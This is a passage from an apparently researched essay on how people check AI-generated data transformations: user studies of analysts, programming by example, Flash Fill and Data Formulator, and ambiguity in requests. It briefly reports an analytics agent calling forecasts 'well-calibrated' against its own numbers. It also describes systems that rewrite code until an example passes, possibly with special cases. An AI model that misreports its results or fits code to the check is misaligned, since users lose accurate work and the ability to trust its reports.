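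Gu and colleagues recorded 52 checks, each by one participant on one task. In 41 of them, the participant began with the procedure, trying to understand what the AI had done. They typically read the explanation for an overview and the code for details. One participant who had never used Python worked out how to do the task in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared those steps with the AI's explanation and code comments. In the other 11 checks, participants began with the data and considered whether it made sense.

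Participants often turned to the data when something looked wrong. On 31 occasions they noticed a possible issue but had not yet confirmed an error, and on 17 of these they then examined the data. In 13 of the 17, they had been following the procedure until then. For example, one participant noticed that a search for the top-rated Nivea products had ignored a brand called "Nivea Men", then filtered the original table for Nivea and looked up individual products.

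Some of these suspicions came from general knowledge. One participant saw a film in the results and said, "Jurassic World is not a Bollywood movie". Another thought 2,800 flights a day was a lot. Other suspicions came from the AI's stated assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the explanation included the assumption that a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, but the column was actually a flag. Gu and colleagues observed that participants often found errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions.

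General knowledge is unlikely to help users notice that a moving average covers the wrong seven days, but a sentence in the explanation such as "each value averages the current day and the previous six" might.

### When a careful check confirms a wrong answer

Two of the analysts accepted wrong answers partly because they relied on the AI's procedure. One was checking the AI's answer to a request for the number of items bought in November and later returned. "Items" can mean different products or individual units. The request meant products, but the AI counted units, so three returned copies of one product would count as three. The analyst went through the original orders by hand, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be, and accepted the answer when it matched.

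The match was no evidence that the AI had interpreted the request correctly, because an expectation taken from the program will agree with the program's output whether or not that output is what the user wanted. The other analyst at first doubted a table of incoming flights but became more confident after comparing the explanation and code with the data, even though the AI had applied its filters in the wrong order and counted bookings instead of flights.

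Users are safer working out an expected value from the original table and their own idea of the result. Someone who wants centred averages can average the temperatures for 2 to 8 January by hand and get 46.43. That number should be in the row for 5 January. If it is in the row for 8 January, the program has used a trailing window. The calculation takes a minute, and to do it the user has to decide which seven days they mean before they look at the program's answer.

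Totals can also mislead. One task asked for the shows in each language and genre as percentages. The AI's percentages added up to 100 across the languages within each genre, but the intended ones added up to 100 across the genres within each language. An analyst said they would feel confident at a glance if the percentages came to 100, and the AI's table passes that test if the reader adds up the languages. The wording of the request arguably fits the AI's version better than the intended one, so a reader who compared the code with the request alone might not have objected either.

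Gu and colleagues do not report what share of the errors participants found. Their appendix does list the stages of every check, which allows a rough count:

| The AI's answer | Number of checks | Checks in which the analyst noticed a possible issue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 39 | 28 (72%) |
| Correct | 13 | 6 (46%) |

These figures are not detection rates, because the issue an analyst noticed may not have been the real error, and an analyst may have recognised an error and rejected the answer in a single step, which would not appear in the right-hand column. Three of the 52 checks ended without a verdict. Analysts suspected a problem in almost half of the checks where there was none, so a suspicion was weak evidence of an error until they had followed it up. They were expecting errors, and a user who isn't expecting them may raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems.

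### Judging an explanation without the code

Many business users can't read code, so they depend on what the AI tells them about it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well such users can find flaws. Ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, and had no professional experience in programming or data science, judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for an imaginary television maker. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, had written the code and described its methods and results. Participants saw only the descriptions, which the researchers had corrected wherever they didn't match the code.

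To encourage careful reading, Virk and Liu included a highlighted warning in every task that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three who did best received a bonus worth 75% of the basic pay. Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

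| Flaw in the AI's analysis | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Tried only a price of $1,000 when the task was to find the best price from $800 to $1,200 | 5 of 10 |
| Ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales | A minority |
| Never considered raising spending or other factors above their past levels to increase sales | None |
| Left out useful variables when the task was to add them | None |

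Participants could notice the single price without using statistics, by comparing the request with the description, but half of them missed it. The holidays called for basic marketing knowledge, which participants had but often did not apply in an unfamiliar technical setting. Some of their objections were also mistaken. For example, one participant thought a model needs more data for testing than for training.

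Participants noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. Hu and colleagues saw a similar weakness in language models, which were least likely to ask about decisions that the input gave no clue about. Unstated choices about data may therefore go unnoticed. For example, the explanation "calculated the 7-day moving average" contains no wrong step, and readers have to think of the missing detail themselves.

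A second survey, with 18 participants, tested two changes to the format. Eight of nine participants noticed that the AI had tried only one price when the description listed the AI's steps one by one, but only four of nine noticed when the description also gave two alternatives for each step. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives were too technical and may have overwhelmed people, although participants who saw them found the most flaws in four of the other tasks. The groups were small, and the second survey used newly generated analyses, so the format may not explain the whole difference from the first survey.

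These participants had no table of results to inspect, and most of the flaws concerned statistical method, not the reshaping of a table, so their results are a poor guide to how often someone would catch a wrong column in their own spreadsheet. A study by Kabir and colleagues, cited by O'Brien, has similar limits. People with moderate programming experience reviewed ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and failed to identify the incorrect parts in 39% of the answers.

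### Checking the work of data agents

Newer systems carry out many steps in a row, so users have more to check and less chance to see each step. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten scientists who used Claude Science, an AI agent from Anthropic, on their own images of tissue. The analysis turns an image into a table with one row per cell, which requires the program to decide where each cell ends. Because there is no answer key for these boundaries, scientists lay them over the image and see whether they follow the visible cells.

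All ten participants inspected images to assess the agent's work, and eight had trouble following what it was doing while it ran. One participant asked the agent to check the boundaries and got fixed plots and counts of suspicious cells, but wanted to look at the cells themselves and went back to napari, a separate image viewer, within five minutes. Three others used napari during their sessions. Another scientist was unsure why the agent was still running after it had removed the background from an image, so they looked through its files and logs and then confirmed in napari that the background was gone.

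Hugie and colleagues rated how closely participants inspected a result at 209 moments. Participants carried on without looking at an available result at only eight of these. But they were thinking aloud in front of two researchers, which may have made them more careful than usual. The ratings also don't measure whether participants would have caught an error. The scientists had knowledge of their own samples and a source image to compare with the result, while the business users in Virk and Liu's surveys had neither.

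A reviewer can inspect an agent's answer and still approve a faulty analysis. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes nine outputs from two business analytics agents that a human reviewer passed but that were counted as failures after an automatic check flagged them. Five involved database queries with an unsuitable filter that happened to return correct results, so inspecting the results could not have revealed the problem. In the other four, the agent called forecasts "well-calibrated" although its own calculations showed they were consistently biased in one direction. The reviewer could have seen this by comparing the agent's conclusion with its numbers.

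The automatic check used a language model that could see the full query and written criteria specifying the correct query patterns. Someone had therefore already written down part of the intent, which a person typing a one-off request for a moving average usually has not done.

Better displays may not prevent misplaced confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped 12 participants find an agent's errors faster, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

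## What does an example row tell the system, and what does it leave open?

A value the user worked out by hand, such as the centred average of 46.43 for 5 January, can also serve as an example row. In programming by example, the system has only such rows to work from and must find a program that produces them.

The system receives pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and looks for a program p such that p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every pair. For the moving average, each x is the column of temperatures and a date, and y is the value the user wants on that date. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, count a program as successful only if it also gives the right outputs for inputs that were not in the examples. The user cares about those inputs because the example rows already have their answers.

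Let K(E) be the set of programs in L that are consistent with the examples E. Adding an example (x, y) removes every program p with p(x) ≠ y, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. It stays the same when every program in it already produces y from x, so an example is useful only if the consistent programs produce different outputs for its input.

For the moving average, the disagreement on a given day is easy to calculate. Subtracting the trailing average from the centred one leaves

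C(d) − T(d) = [x(d+1) + x(d+2) + x(d+3) − x(d−4) − x(d−5) − x(d−6)] / 7.

An example for day d therefore distinguishes the two windows unless these two groups of three days have the same total. Daily temperatures rarely produce equal totals, so almost any row from the middle of the year is enough to tell the windows apart. But no such row shows how to handle the end of the year. Centred programs that differ only in how they handle the last three days of December all give 46.43 for 5 January, and only an example from those three days can distinguish them.

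### One row, three rules

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) lists several rules that all extract "706" from the phone number 425-706-7709. The table applies three of them to that number and two others.

| Rule | 425-706-7709 | 206-555-0142 | 1-425-706-7709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the second number | 706 | 555 | 425 |
| Take the second-last group of letters or digits | 706 | 555 | 706 |
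| Take everything between the first and last hyphens | 706 | 555 | 425-706 |

If the user types 706 beside the first number, all three rules fit. Typing 555 beside the second number changes nothing, because all three rules already give 555 there. Typing 706 beside the third number leaves only the second rule.

Rules outside the table may also fit the examples. "Start eight characters from the end and take three" also gives 706, 555 and 706. It fails on 1-425-706-7709x12, where it gives "-77", but the user would supply that example only if they thought of phone numbers with extensions.

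Gulwani points out that the user can stop once the remaining programs produce the same output for every row in the spreadsheet, even if several programs remain. That works for a one-off job, but a spreadsheet that receives new rows each month may later include a row for which their outputs differ.

One of Gulwani's colleagues, Ben Zorn, got a correct result from a rule he had not intended. He wanted to add up the visits to web pages in his pictures directory, so he gave examples that copied the number of visits when the address contained "pictures" and gave 0 otherwise. The tool's program filled in the rest by checking whether the address contained six slashes, instead of looking for the word "pictures". This worked because all the picture pages had six slashes and no other pages did. A new page placed directly in the pictures directory would have had five slashes, and the program would have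 counted its visits as 0.

### Storing and ranking the consistent programs

Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) report in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* that up to 10^30 programs can be consistent with a few examples in a typical session. No computer could list that many, but the programs share most of their parts, so a system can store the parts instead.

A program that copies a piece of text needs one rule for where the piece starts and another for where it ends. If 1,000 starting rules and 1,000 ending rules fit the example, they can be combined into a million programs, but the system stores only the two lists, which hold 2,000 rules in total. The same method works for outputs made of several pieces. The 12 characters of "425-706-7709" can be cut into consecutive pieces in 2,048 ways, but these use only 78 different pieces, counting identical text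 at different positions separately. The system works out how to produce each piece once and reuses the result in every program that includes the piece.

When a second example arrives, the system compares the stored parts and keeps the starting rules and ending rules that fit both examples. It never has to write out the full programs. In *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) report that for about 50 tasks involving lookups in other tables, a structure averaging 600 symbols typically represented 10^20 programs.

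The system still has to pick one program to run. Gulwani's tool ranks simple, general programs highest. A program that copies "706" from the input ranks above one that prints a fixed "706" in every row, and a program that locates text by a marker such as a hyphen ranks above one that counts characters. This ranking settles every choice that the examples leave open, so it is a guess about what people usually want. The guess was often good on the more than 100 tasks that Gulwani collected from help forums and Microsoft's Excel team. One round was typically enough when the user began with an example of each format in the data, and no task took more than four rounds.

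These tools are fast and predictable because their language L is small. L covers cutting and joining text, but Gulwani's version had no arithmetic, so the tool could not compute a moving average however many examples the user gave.

For tasks that change a table's layout, the example is a small table. Gulwani and colleagues describe a spreadsheet with one row per person and one column per test. A user wanted to turn it into a table with one row for each person and test date. Andrew has dates for all three tests, while Ben and Carl each have a blank. The user's example includes all three people, and the blanks produce no rows in the output. If the user had given only Andrew's part of the table, a program that skips blanks and a program that writes a row with an empty date would both have matched the example.

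### Flash Fill and the exceptions nobody notices

Gulwani's work led to Flash Fill, a feature of Excel 2013 that Mayer and colleagues describe as the first mass-market product for programming by example. The user types the desired result beside one or more rows of data, and Excel fills in the rest of the column. According to Microsoft's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, the early demonstrations took several clicks and a lot of setup, and the product team worked to make the feature simple enough for people who barely know Excel.

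An example can leave a case open. In a Microsoft tutorial, the user types a last name, first name and middle initial in the desired format, and Flash Fill completes most of the column but has trouble with people who have no middle name. It fills in the remaining name after the user provides an example without a middle initial.

The user in the tutorial sees the problem, but might miss it in a column of 10,000 names. John Walkenbach, a well-known author of Excel textbooks, called Flash Fill a great concept that can also lead to lots of bad data. Mayer and colleagues quote him as saying that most of the extracted data will be fine, but there may be "exceptions that you don't notice unless you examine the results very carefully". Gulwani's research prototype had highlighted the cells where programs consistent with the examples gave different outputs, so that users would know where to look.

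Flash Fill also gives the user no rule to inspect. *Formula by Example like Flash Fill but actually useful* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, explains that Flash Fill writes fixed values, which do not change when the source data does. A newer Excel feature, Formula by Example, instead produces an ordinary formula that the user can read and that also applies to later rows, including any unlike the examples.

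### When the system also has a description

A language model can write in a general-purpose language such as Python, so it can attempt far more tasks than Flash Fill. But a larger language also contains more wrong programs that fit the examples. In Python, there is always a program that stores the example rows, returns the stored answers for those inputs and returns nonsense for everything else.

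A description in words excludes most such programs. As before, S is the set of programs that satisfy the user's description, and U is the set the user would accept. Given both a description and examples, the system should return a program in both S and K(E). A misreading is a program in S and K(E) but not in U. For example, the words "7-day moving average" exclude a program that merely stores answers, and the value 46.43 for 5 January excludes a trailing window. A program that mishandles 31 December can still satisfy both the description and the example.

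The user can put examples in the request to guide the model as it writes the program. This seems to help, because in tests by Richter and Papadakis, unclear descriptions did much less damage when they came with sample inputs and outputs. The system can also run the finished program on the examples and discard it if any output is wrong.

The same example can be used to request a transformation and to check the result, but it is then a weaker test, because the model was given the answer and may have written code to fit it. A user who has worked out three rows by hand could put two in the request and keep the third for checking. If the program gets the third row right, that is better evidence that its rule is correct.

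A rule that fits the examples can still be wrong, and Li and Ellis's experiments give some idea of how often this happens. They gave a language model examples without any description, had it generate many programs, discarded those that failed on the examples and returned one of the rest at random. On a set of difficult text-editing problems, their best model returned a program that passed every hidden test for 82% of problems. It generated at least one such program for 88%. For 6% of problems, then, the system had generated a correct program but returned another that fitted the examples and was wrong on other inputs. Flash Fill, which they tested in Excel for Mac, solved 33%.

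The 82% came from a model that Li and Ellis had fine-tuned, or trained further, on many artificial problems of the same kind. They found that language models without this training were poor at programming from examples alone. *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) cites a second study, by Fu and colleagues, that reached the same conclusion. Fine-tuning helped less on unfamiliar problems. A smaller version of the model solved 76% of the difficult text problems after training on similar ones, but 59% after training on an easier set.

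The fine-tuned model almost never wrote a correct program on its first try. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts, and the examples filtered out the failures. Li and Ellis suggest that a model's tendency to guess wildly is therefore an advantage here, since a wrong guess wastes only the time to run it. But when a system tests hundreds of programs on a handful of examples, some may pass by accident, as the slash-counting rule did.

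### Language models and example tables

Zhang and Park (2025) tested this approach on tables in *PBE Meets LLM*. They gave a model an input table and the desired output table, asked for a Python function that turns the first into the second, and ran the function on a new table. The tasks came from the test collections of two older systems, Foofah and Microsoft's Prose, which search through combinations of built-in operations. Foofah's tasks mostly involve rearranging tables, while Prose's involve editing text and other spreadsheet work.

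| System | Score on Prose's tasks | Score on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 94.9% | 47.3% |
| Foofah | 30.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o, repeated attempts with a second model listing errors | 87.3% | 84.6% |
| Foofah first, then GPT-4o with repeated attempts | 88.3% | 86.3% |

Each older system did well on its own collection and badly on the other, while GPT-4o did fairly well on both. GPT-4o could also use general knowledge that no one had built into the older systems, such as the standard code for Basque, "eu". Other language models scored lower than GPT-4o on a single attempt, with Claude 3.5 at 71.4%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 47.1% and Llama 2 at 17.2%.

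In the repeated attempts, the system ran GPT-4o's function on the example table and, if the output was wrong, returned the function and its output to GPT-4o for correction. It is hard to say how much this helped by itself, because the reported scores are inconsistent. Zhang and Park report an average of 78.6% for the version without a second model, slightly below the single attempt's score. But its scores on the five groups of tasks range from 81.3% to 87.6%, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts.

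The combined method tries Foofah first and calls GPT-4o only when Foofah fails to find a suitable program. It passed 16% of the test cases in Foofah's collection to GPT-4o and 79% of those in Prose's. GPT-4o solved just under half of the cases it received in each collection.

That is consistent with an overall score of 86.3% because the scores give partial credit for each correct cell. If a solved case is one with no wrong cells, the combined method solved at most 57% of Prose's cases, despite its score of 88.3%. The lower figure matters more to a user who needs a correct table. Partial credit may also help explain why these results look so much better than Li and Ellis's results for models without fine-tuning, though the tasks differed too.

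In one failure that Zhang and Park describe, each input row contained an account number, a second number and an amount, and the task was to collect the amounts for an account into a single row. In the example, the second numbers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and 4. GPT-4o's function used them as positions in the output row, which worked on the example. In the new table, the second numbers were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and the function crashed. The user would at least have seen an error message, whereas a function that left gaps at the missing positions would have produced a plausible table with the amounts in the wrong columns. This kind of ambiguity led to failure in 87% of the test cases it affected.

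The other task was to extract authors' years of death. GPT-4o's function turned "2-Dec-65" into 2065, which Zhang and Park attribute to a lack of common sense. But the example table included "6-Nov-62" with the output 1962 and "21-May-00" with the output 2000. Any simple cut-off between the centuries that fits those two rows would also put 65 in the 1900s, so the function probably got its own example wrong. Running it on the example would have exposed the mistake, whereas the same check on the accounts function would have found no error.

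The same example gives 2025 as the output for an author marked "Living". This could mean the current year or the fixed number 2025, and a program for either reading would have given the same output until the end of 2025. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, and they are less likely to give a dead author a date in the future. They may also pick the intended reading of "Living" more often, but the example can't confirm their choice because it fits both programs.

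### The examples people choose

A system can sometimes infer more from an example than which programs it excludes, by considering which examples the user could have given instead. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu, 2022) points out that most systems instead treat examples as if they were chosen at random.

Suppose a table holds temperatures for many cities, and the user can mark rows to keep but not rows to drop. The system must choose between two filters, "keep Seattle" and "keep Seattle and Atlanta". The user marks one Seattle row. Both filters keep that row, so a literal listener gives each a probability of 1/2.

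Now suppose the user picks the example that would best help a literal listener. A user who wants only Seattle has to mark a Seattle row. A user who wants both cities can mark either, but an Atlanta row would make a literal listener certain, while a Seattle row leaves the probability at 1/2. If the user picks examples in proportion to these probabilities, an Atlanta row has a chance of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and a Seattle row has a chance of 1/3. The system can then reason backwards from the Seattle row:

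P(keep only Seattle) = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

The probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4 because someone who wanted Atlanta would probably have marked it. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), Pu, Ellis and colleagues built a system that reasons this way about simple grid patterns. They found that people communicated better with it than with one that took their examples literally.

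Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, tested the idea on regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings and not others. Eleven participants tried to convey 340 patterns to several models. They gave one string at a time, said whether it matched, and saw the model's best guess after each. A model trained on random examples found the right pattern within ten turns in 43.4% of cases, compared with 66.1% for a model trained on informative examples generated automatically with the method above.

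These participants knew the exact pattern and chose strings to convey it. A spreadsheet user may fill in the top row just because it comes first. If that row is for Seattle, the absence of an Atlanta example is not evidence of what the user wants, and a system that treats the row as a deliberate choice will become more confident than it should. Gulwani saw on help forums that users' first examples often failed to represent their data. In one exchange, an expert wrote a rule from the first examples, and the user then found two more rows, each of which broke the latest version of the rule.

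To choose useful examples, a user can look for rows that differ from those already given, such as rows with a blank, a tie, a name with no middle initial, or the last day of the year. These rows are informative because programs that give the same output for ordinary rows often give different outputs for them. But the user has to think of the unusual case first, and people who forgot to mention a case in the description may well forget it again in the examples.

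### When the example is wrong

Users also make mistakes in their examples. One user of Gulwani's tool wanted first names followed by a last initial, and typed "Otis, D." for Otis Daniels, "Mary, L." for Mary Leslie and, misspelling the name, "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones. No single rule fitted all three. When this happens, the tool usually looks for a condition that separates the examples into cases, such as phone numbers with and without an area code, and learns a rule for each. It found no such condition here because the three inputs have the same form, so it set the misspelled example aside, learned a rule from the other two and suggested "Kimberly, J." as a correction.

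This works because the correct examples outnumber the wrong one, and nothing in the wrong example's input explains why its output is different. With only two examples, the tool could not have determined which was wrong. If Kimberly had been the only person with a middle initial, the tool might have treated the misspelling as part of the rule for names with middle initials.

A wrong number can be harder to detect. Suppose the user wants centred averages and correctly works out 47.29 for 1 to 7 January, but enters it beside 7 January instead of 4 January. A trailing average reproduces that example, so a program that uses the wrong window passes the test. If the user instead adds the numbers incorrectly, the correct program fails the test. A system that keeps revising its code until the example passes may replace a correct program with a wrong one, perhaps by adding a special case for that date.

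Rounding can also make a correct program fail the test. A program that returns 46.428571 does not exactly match an example of 46.43, so the test has to allow a small difference. If the two differ by more than that, the user should recalculate the example before asking the system to change the code.

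## Does it help to see several candidate programs with sample results?

To give an example row, the user has to work out the right output, whereas a user who sees several candidate programs with their outputs only has to recognise the right one. The idea is older than language models. *Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples* (2012) suggests that when users want a reusable script, the system could list its highest-ranked programs for them to choose from. Data Formulator, the charting tool in which the invented user Megan asked for a moving average, does something similar with programs from a language model.

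### How Data Formulator produces its candidates

To add a column, a user names it, picks the columns to calculate it from, and describes the calculation in a few words. The tool turns this into a prompt containing the description, sample values from the chosen columns, and the first line of a function for the model to complete.

A calculation may need only the current row, as a temperature difference does, or other rows too, as a moving average does. The tool can't determine which in advance, so it writes two prompts. In one, the function receives the values from a single row. In the other, it also receives the row's position and the full list of temperatures. The tool sends both prompts to Codex, the early OpenAI model for writing code that Wang and colleagues used, and requests five completions.

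Next, the tool runs the completed functions on sample values and drops any that crash or return an error. A program that runs but averages the wrong seven days stays in. The tool displays only the first remaining program on a small card, so users see the other candidates only if they open a larger window. That window shows every candidate's code with a table of sample inputs and outputs, and the user can accept one, edit its code or reword the request.

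Reshaping works differently because people who don't know terms like "pivot" find it hard to describe. The original table has one temperature column for both cities, but a chart of Atlanta's temperatures against Seattle's needs a column for each. The user names the two new columns and types a few values for each. The tool then shows a small table with two Atlanta temperatures, 45 and 47, filled in, and the user adds Seattle's temperatures for the same days, 51 and 45.

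A search program then tries combinations of four operations: turning columns into rows, turning rows into columns, splitting one column into two, and splitting a list into separate rows. If T is the original table and E is the user's small table, it looks for a program p such that

E ⊆ p(T).

A program's output only has to contain the example rows, so two rows can be enough to specify a 366-row table. More than one program may meet this requirement, but Wang and colleagues report that in practice the search returns only the correct one, because it has so few operations to combine.

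### One choice the candidates reveal and one they hide

To get the temperature difference between the two cities, Megan types "Calculate seattle atlanta temp diff" and gets two candidates. One keeps the sign of the difference, while the other returns its absolute value.

| Date | Seattle (°F) | Atlanta (°F) | Signed difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 51 | 45 | 6 | 6 |
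| 2 January | 45 | 47 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 January | 48 | 56 | −8 | 8 |

Megan can see from the second row that the request left a choice open, even if she hadn't thought about signs beforehand, and she picks the signed version. If the sample had contained only 1 January, the two programs' results would have looked the same.

The order of subtraction is still easy to miss when users compare a signed difference with an absolute one. Wang and colleagues introduce the chart as a way to show how much warmer Atlanta is than Seattle, but their finished table subtracts Atlanta's temperature from Seattle's, so the numbers are negative when Atlanta is warmer.

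The moving average is harder to check, because Wang and colleagues describe no centred candidate for Megan to compare with her trailing average. She will notice the problem only if she already knows that she wants a centred window, whereas the two temperature differences would have alerted even a user who had never thought about the choice.

Showing several candidates helps with a misreading only if at least one candidate avoids it. If the user wants a centred window but the model chooses a trailing one 95% of the time, five candidates will include a centred one in only about 23% of cases. In the rest, all five use the wrong days.

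Users may even take the agreement as reassurance. *HiLDe* (2025) tested a tool that lets programmers explore alternatives to the code a model suggests. When using an ordinary assistant instead, five participants wrongly treated a suggestion's frequency as a sign that it was correct. After seeing the alternatives, two participants, including one of those five, seemed puzzled that the model's most likely solution was not the most correct one.

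### Asking for different readings instead of more samples

In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) measured how often candidate programs interpret a request the same way. They wrote 204 sets of three requests for real databases. In each set, one request could mean either of two calculations, and the other two requests each specify one of them. This let them distinguish a model that cannot do a calculation from one that can but doesn't mention it.

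One of the open requests is for the average rental price of films per day. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $6/4, or $1.50. All four models in the study gave the first interpretation, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave the second.

Generating more programs did little to reveal the second reading. On 55 of the sets, the researchers had each model write five programs without explanations. No model's five programs covered both readings in more than 14 sets. A single response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 covered both in 34 sets when it was prompted to state its assumptions and write code for any other reading the request supported.

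This prompt worked less well for the other models. In sets where a model could answer both of the specific requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings of the open request 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. The results also depended on what the request left open. When it left open how to handle ties, no model gave both readings in more than one of 22 sets.

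Xu and colleagues then tried a method that finds the possible readings of a request before writing any code. The model lists the readings, writing each as a complete request. If it finds only one, it answers that one. Otherwise it answers up to four in separate calls, so that each program starts from its own request. The system runs the programs, drops any that fail, merges identical results, and shows the first answer with the others as alternatives.

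| Method | Claude Sonnet 5.5: open requests with both readings | GPT-6 Sol: open requests with both readings |
|---|---|---|
| One response that may include alternatives | 64 of 111 | 47 of 111 |
| Three such responses | 72 of 111 | 60 of 111 |
| List the readings, then answer each separately | 78 of 111 | 62 of 111 |

The third method's lead over three responses is small, only two requests with GPT-6 Sol. Its advantage is clearer on unambiguous requests, where extra answers only distract the user. With GPT-6 Sol, 93.7% of the queries the third method returned for these requests were correct, compared with 82.6% for three responses.

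Listing readings can also miss some of them. On AMBROSIA, a benchmark of ambiguous questions written by people, the third method found every reading for only 32 of 90 questions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 37 with GPT-6 Sol. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) reports that models asked to list readings usually give only some of them, typically the most straightforward. For example, a model may list a trailing moving average but not a centred one.

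When the candidates include the program the user wants, labeling each one makes them easier to compare. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes pairing each answer with a statement of how the model interpreted the request. Two columns of seven-day averages in the forties look much alike, but most people can tell "this day and the six before it" from "three days either side".

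Once the user has picked a reading, the system still has to write a program for it. Xu and colleagues found that adding the choice to the original request as one extra sentence led to a correct program 80.7% of the time. Having a model rewrite the whole request lowered that rate by 8.5 or 10.5 percentage points, depending on the rewriting method. The rewrites usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as part of a formula. Megan took the safer approach in her second attempt at the moving average, keeping her original words and adding the three days on each side.

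In simulated conversations, showing the alternatives with the first answer instead of asking a clarifying question saved 35 to 41 user replies per 100 requests. But the simulated user always recognised the right interpretation, and the researchers did not study what real analysts do with the alternatives.

### What people made of the candidates

Wang and colleagues tested Data Formulator with ten data scientists and applied scientists from a large technology company. After about an hour of training, each participant reproduced six charts, using a short description and a picture of each one. On average they finished all six in under 20 minutes, sometimes with a hint.

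Participants wrote an average of 1.62 prompts for each derived column, and each prompt produced an average of 1.94 candidates. Because that average is below two, some prompts must have produced one candidate or none, which left users nothing to compare. The tool requested at least five completions each time, so most completions never reached the user. Wang and colleagues mention only that the tool dropped programs that failed, but it may also have merged duplicates.

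In interviews afterwards, participants mentioned these features as helpful:

| Feature | Participants |
|---|---|
| Seeing the code | 9 of 10 |
| The table of sample outputs | 7 of 10 |
| Having several candidates | 5 of 10 |
| The example table for reshaping | 3 of 10 |

A participant who didn't mention a feature may still have liked it. Those who valued the candidates said they could choose a correct answer, or at least a promising one to refine. Five participants wanted the table of sample outputs to show more values, or only distinct ones. On some rows, such as 1 January, the signed and absolute differences agree. A longer table is less likely to contain only such rows, and a tool can also search for rows on which the candidates differ.

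The moving average chart took longest, at about four and a half minutes, while the others took between two and four. Wang and colleagues think this was because its code was hard to inspect. Most participants knew programming and data transformation well, so the code would probably help a typical spreadsheet user much less.

During training, three participants filled the example table for reshaping with plausible values that were not in the data. They apparently thought made-up values were enough as an illustration, but the search needs real rows. Reshaping only moves existing values, so if a user pairs Atlanta's 45 with a Seattle number that never occurs on the same day, no correct program can produce that row. Participants suggested adding a column such as the date to the example table, or highlighting the matching rows in the original data.

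The study by Wang and colleagues had no group working without the candidate programs, so it can't establish how much the candidates helped. It also doesn't report how often participants chose a candidate other than the first. Participants rated the trustworthiness of the generated data at 4.7 out of 5, but this rating reflects their confidence and doesn't measure how accurate they were.

Participants also had a picture of the finished chart, which a user with a new question would not have. Someone who had plotted an absolute difference could see that the picture had bars below zero and theirs did not. The picture would help less with the moving average, because using a trailing window instead of a centred one shifts the line by three days, less than 1% of the width of a full-year chart.

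Seeing alternatives might also make people less attached to their first idea. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), four developers suggested that having to compare several solutions would stop them from simply accepting the one that matched their preconceptions, but the researchers did not test this.

### Data Formulator 2 and its single result

The next version of the tool, *Data Formulator 2* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), generates one result at a time instead of side-by-side candidates, and makes that result easy to revise. The user drags existing columns onto a chart's axes, types names for columns that don't exist yet, and can add a short instruction. A language model expands these inputs into a fuller description of the goal and writes Python code for it. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again. The same method handles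 reshaping, so users no longer fill in an example table.

The user sees the chart and the new table, and can open the code and a step-by-step explanation. The tool keeps earlier results in a branching history, and the user can go back to any of them to rerun an instruction, change it, or start a new branch.

Eight employees of a large company used this version to reproduce 16 charts, 12 of which needed a data transformation. The researchers withheld the target picture for the last two charts in each of the two sessions to see how people check a result without an answer to copy. All eight completed the charts, six of them with hints. Two of the hints explained the difference between profit and profit ratio, so the participants who received them were unsure what the task required, as well as whether the program was right.

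Participants spotted most mistakes by looking at the chart. One asked for bars coloured by college major instead of by broader category and got far too many colours. Another got a chart based on the number of women in each major instead of the percentage. To check a filter for films released after 2000, a participant looked at the range of years on the axis and compared the chart with the unfiltered one.

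Participants read the explanation or the code, or looked at values in the table, to check calculations that a chart doesn't make obvious, such as a profit ratio. One participant mainly checked the definitions of new columns and worried less about the code. Some participants checked the early, simple steps and then assumed the more complicated steps built on them were correct.

These checks work well for mistakes that change the number of bars, the colours or the range of an axis, but using a trailing average instead of a centred one changes none of these. Wang and colleagues do not report how many mistakes participants missed.

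One participant wanted the system to ask about unclear requests instead of attempting them. A later release, Microsoft's *Data Formulator 0.7*, has an AI agent that asks clarifying questions about ambiguous requests. Users can also branch into alternative analyses and compare them side by side. But users who branch on their own have to know which alternative to try, so someone who has never heard of a centred average is unlikely to create a branch for one.

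### What current products display

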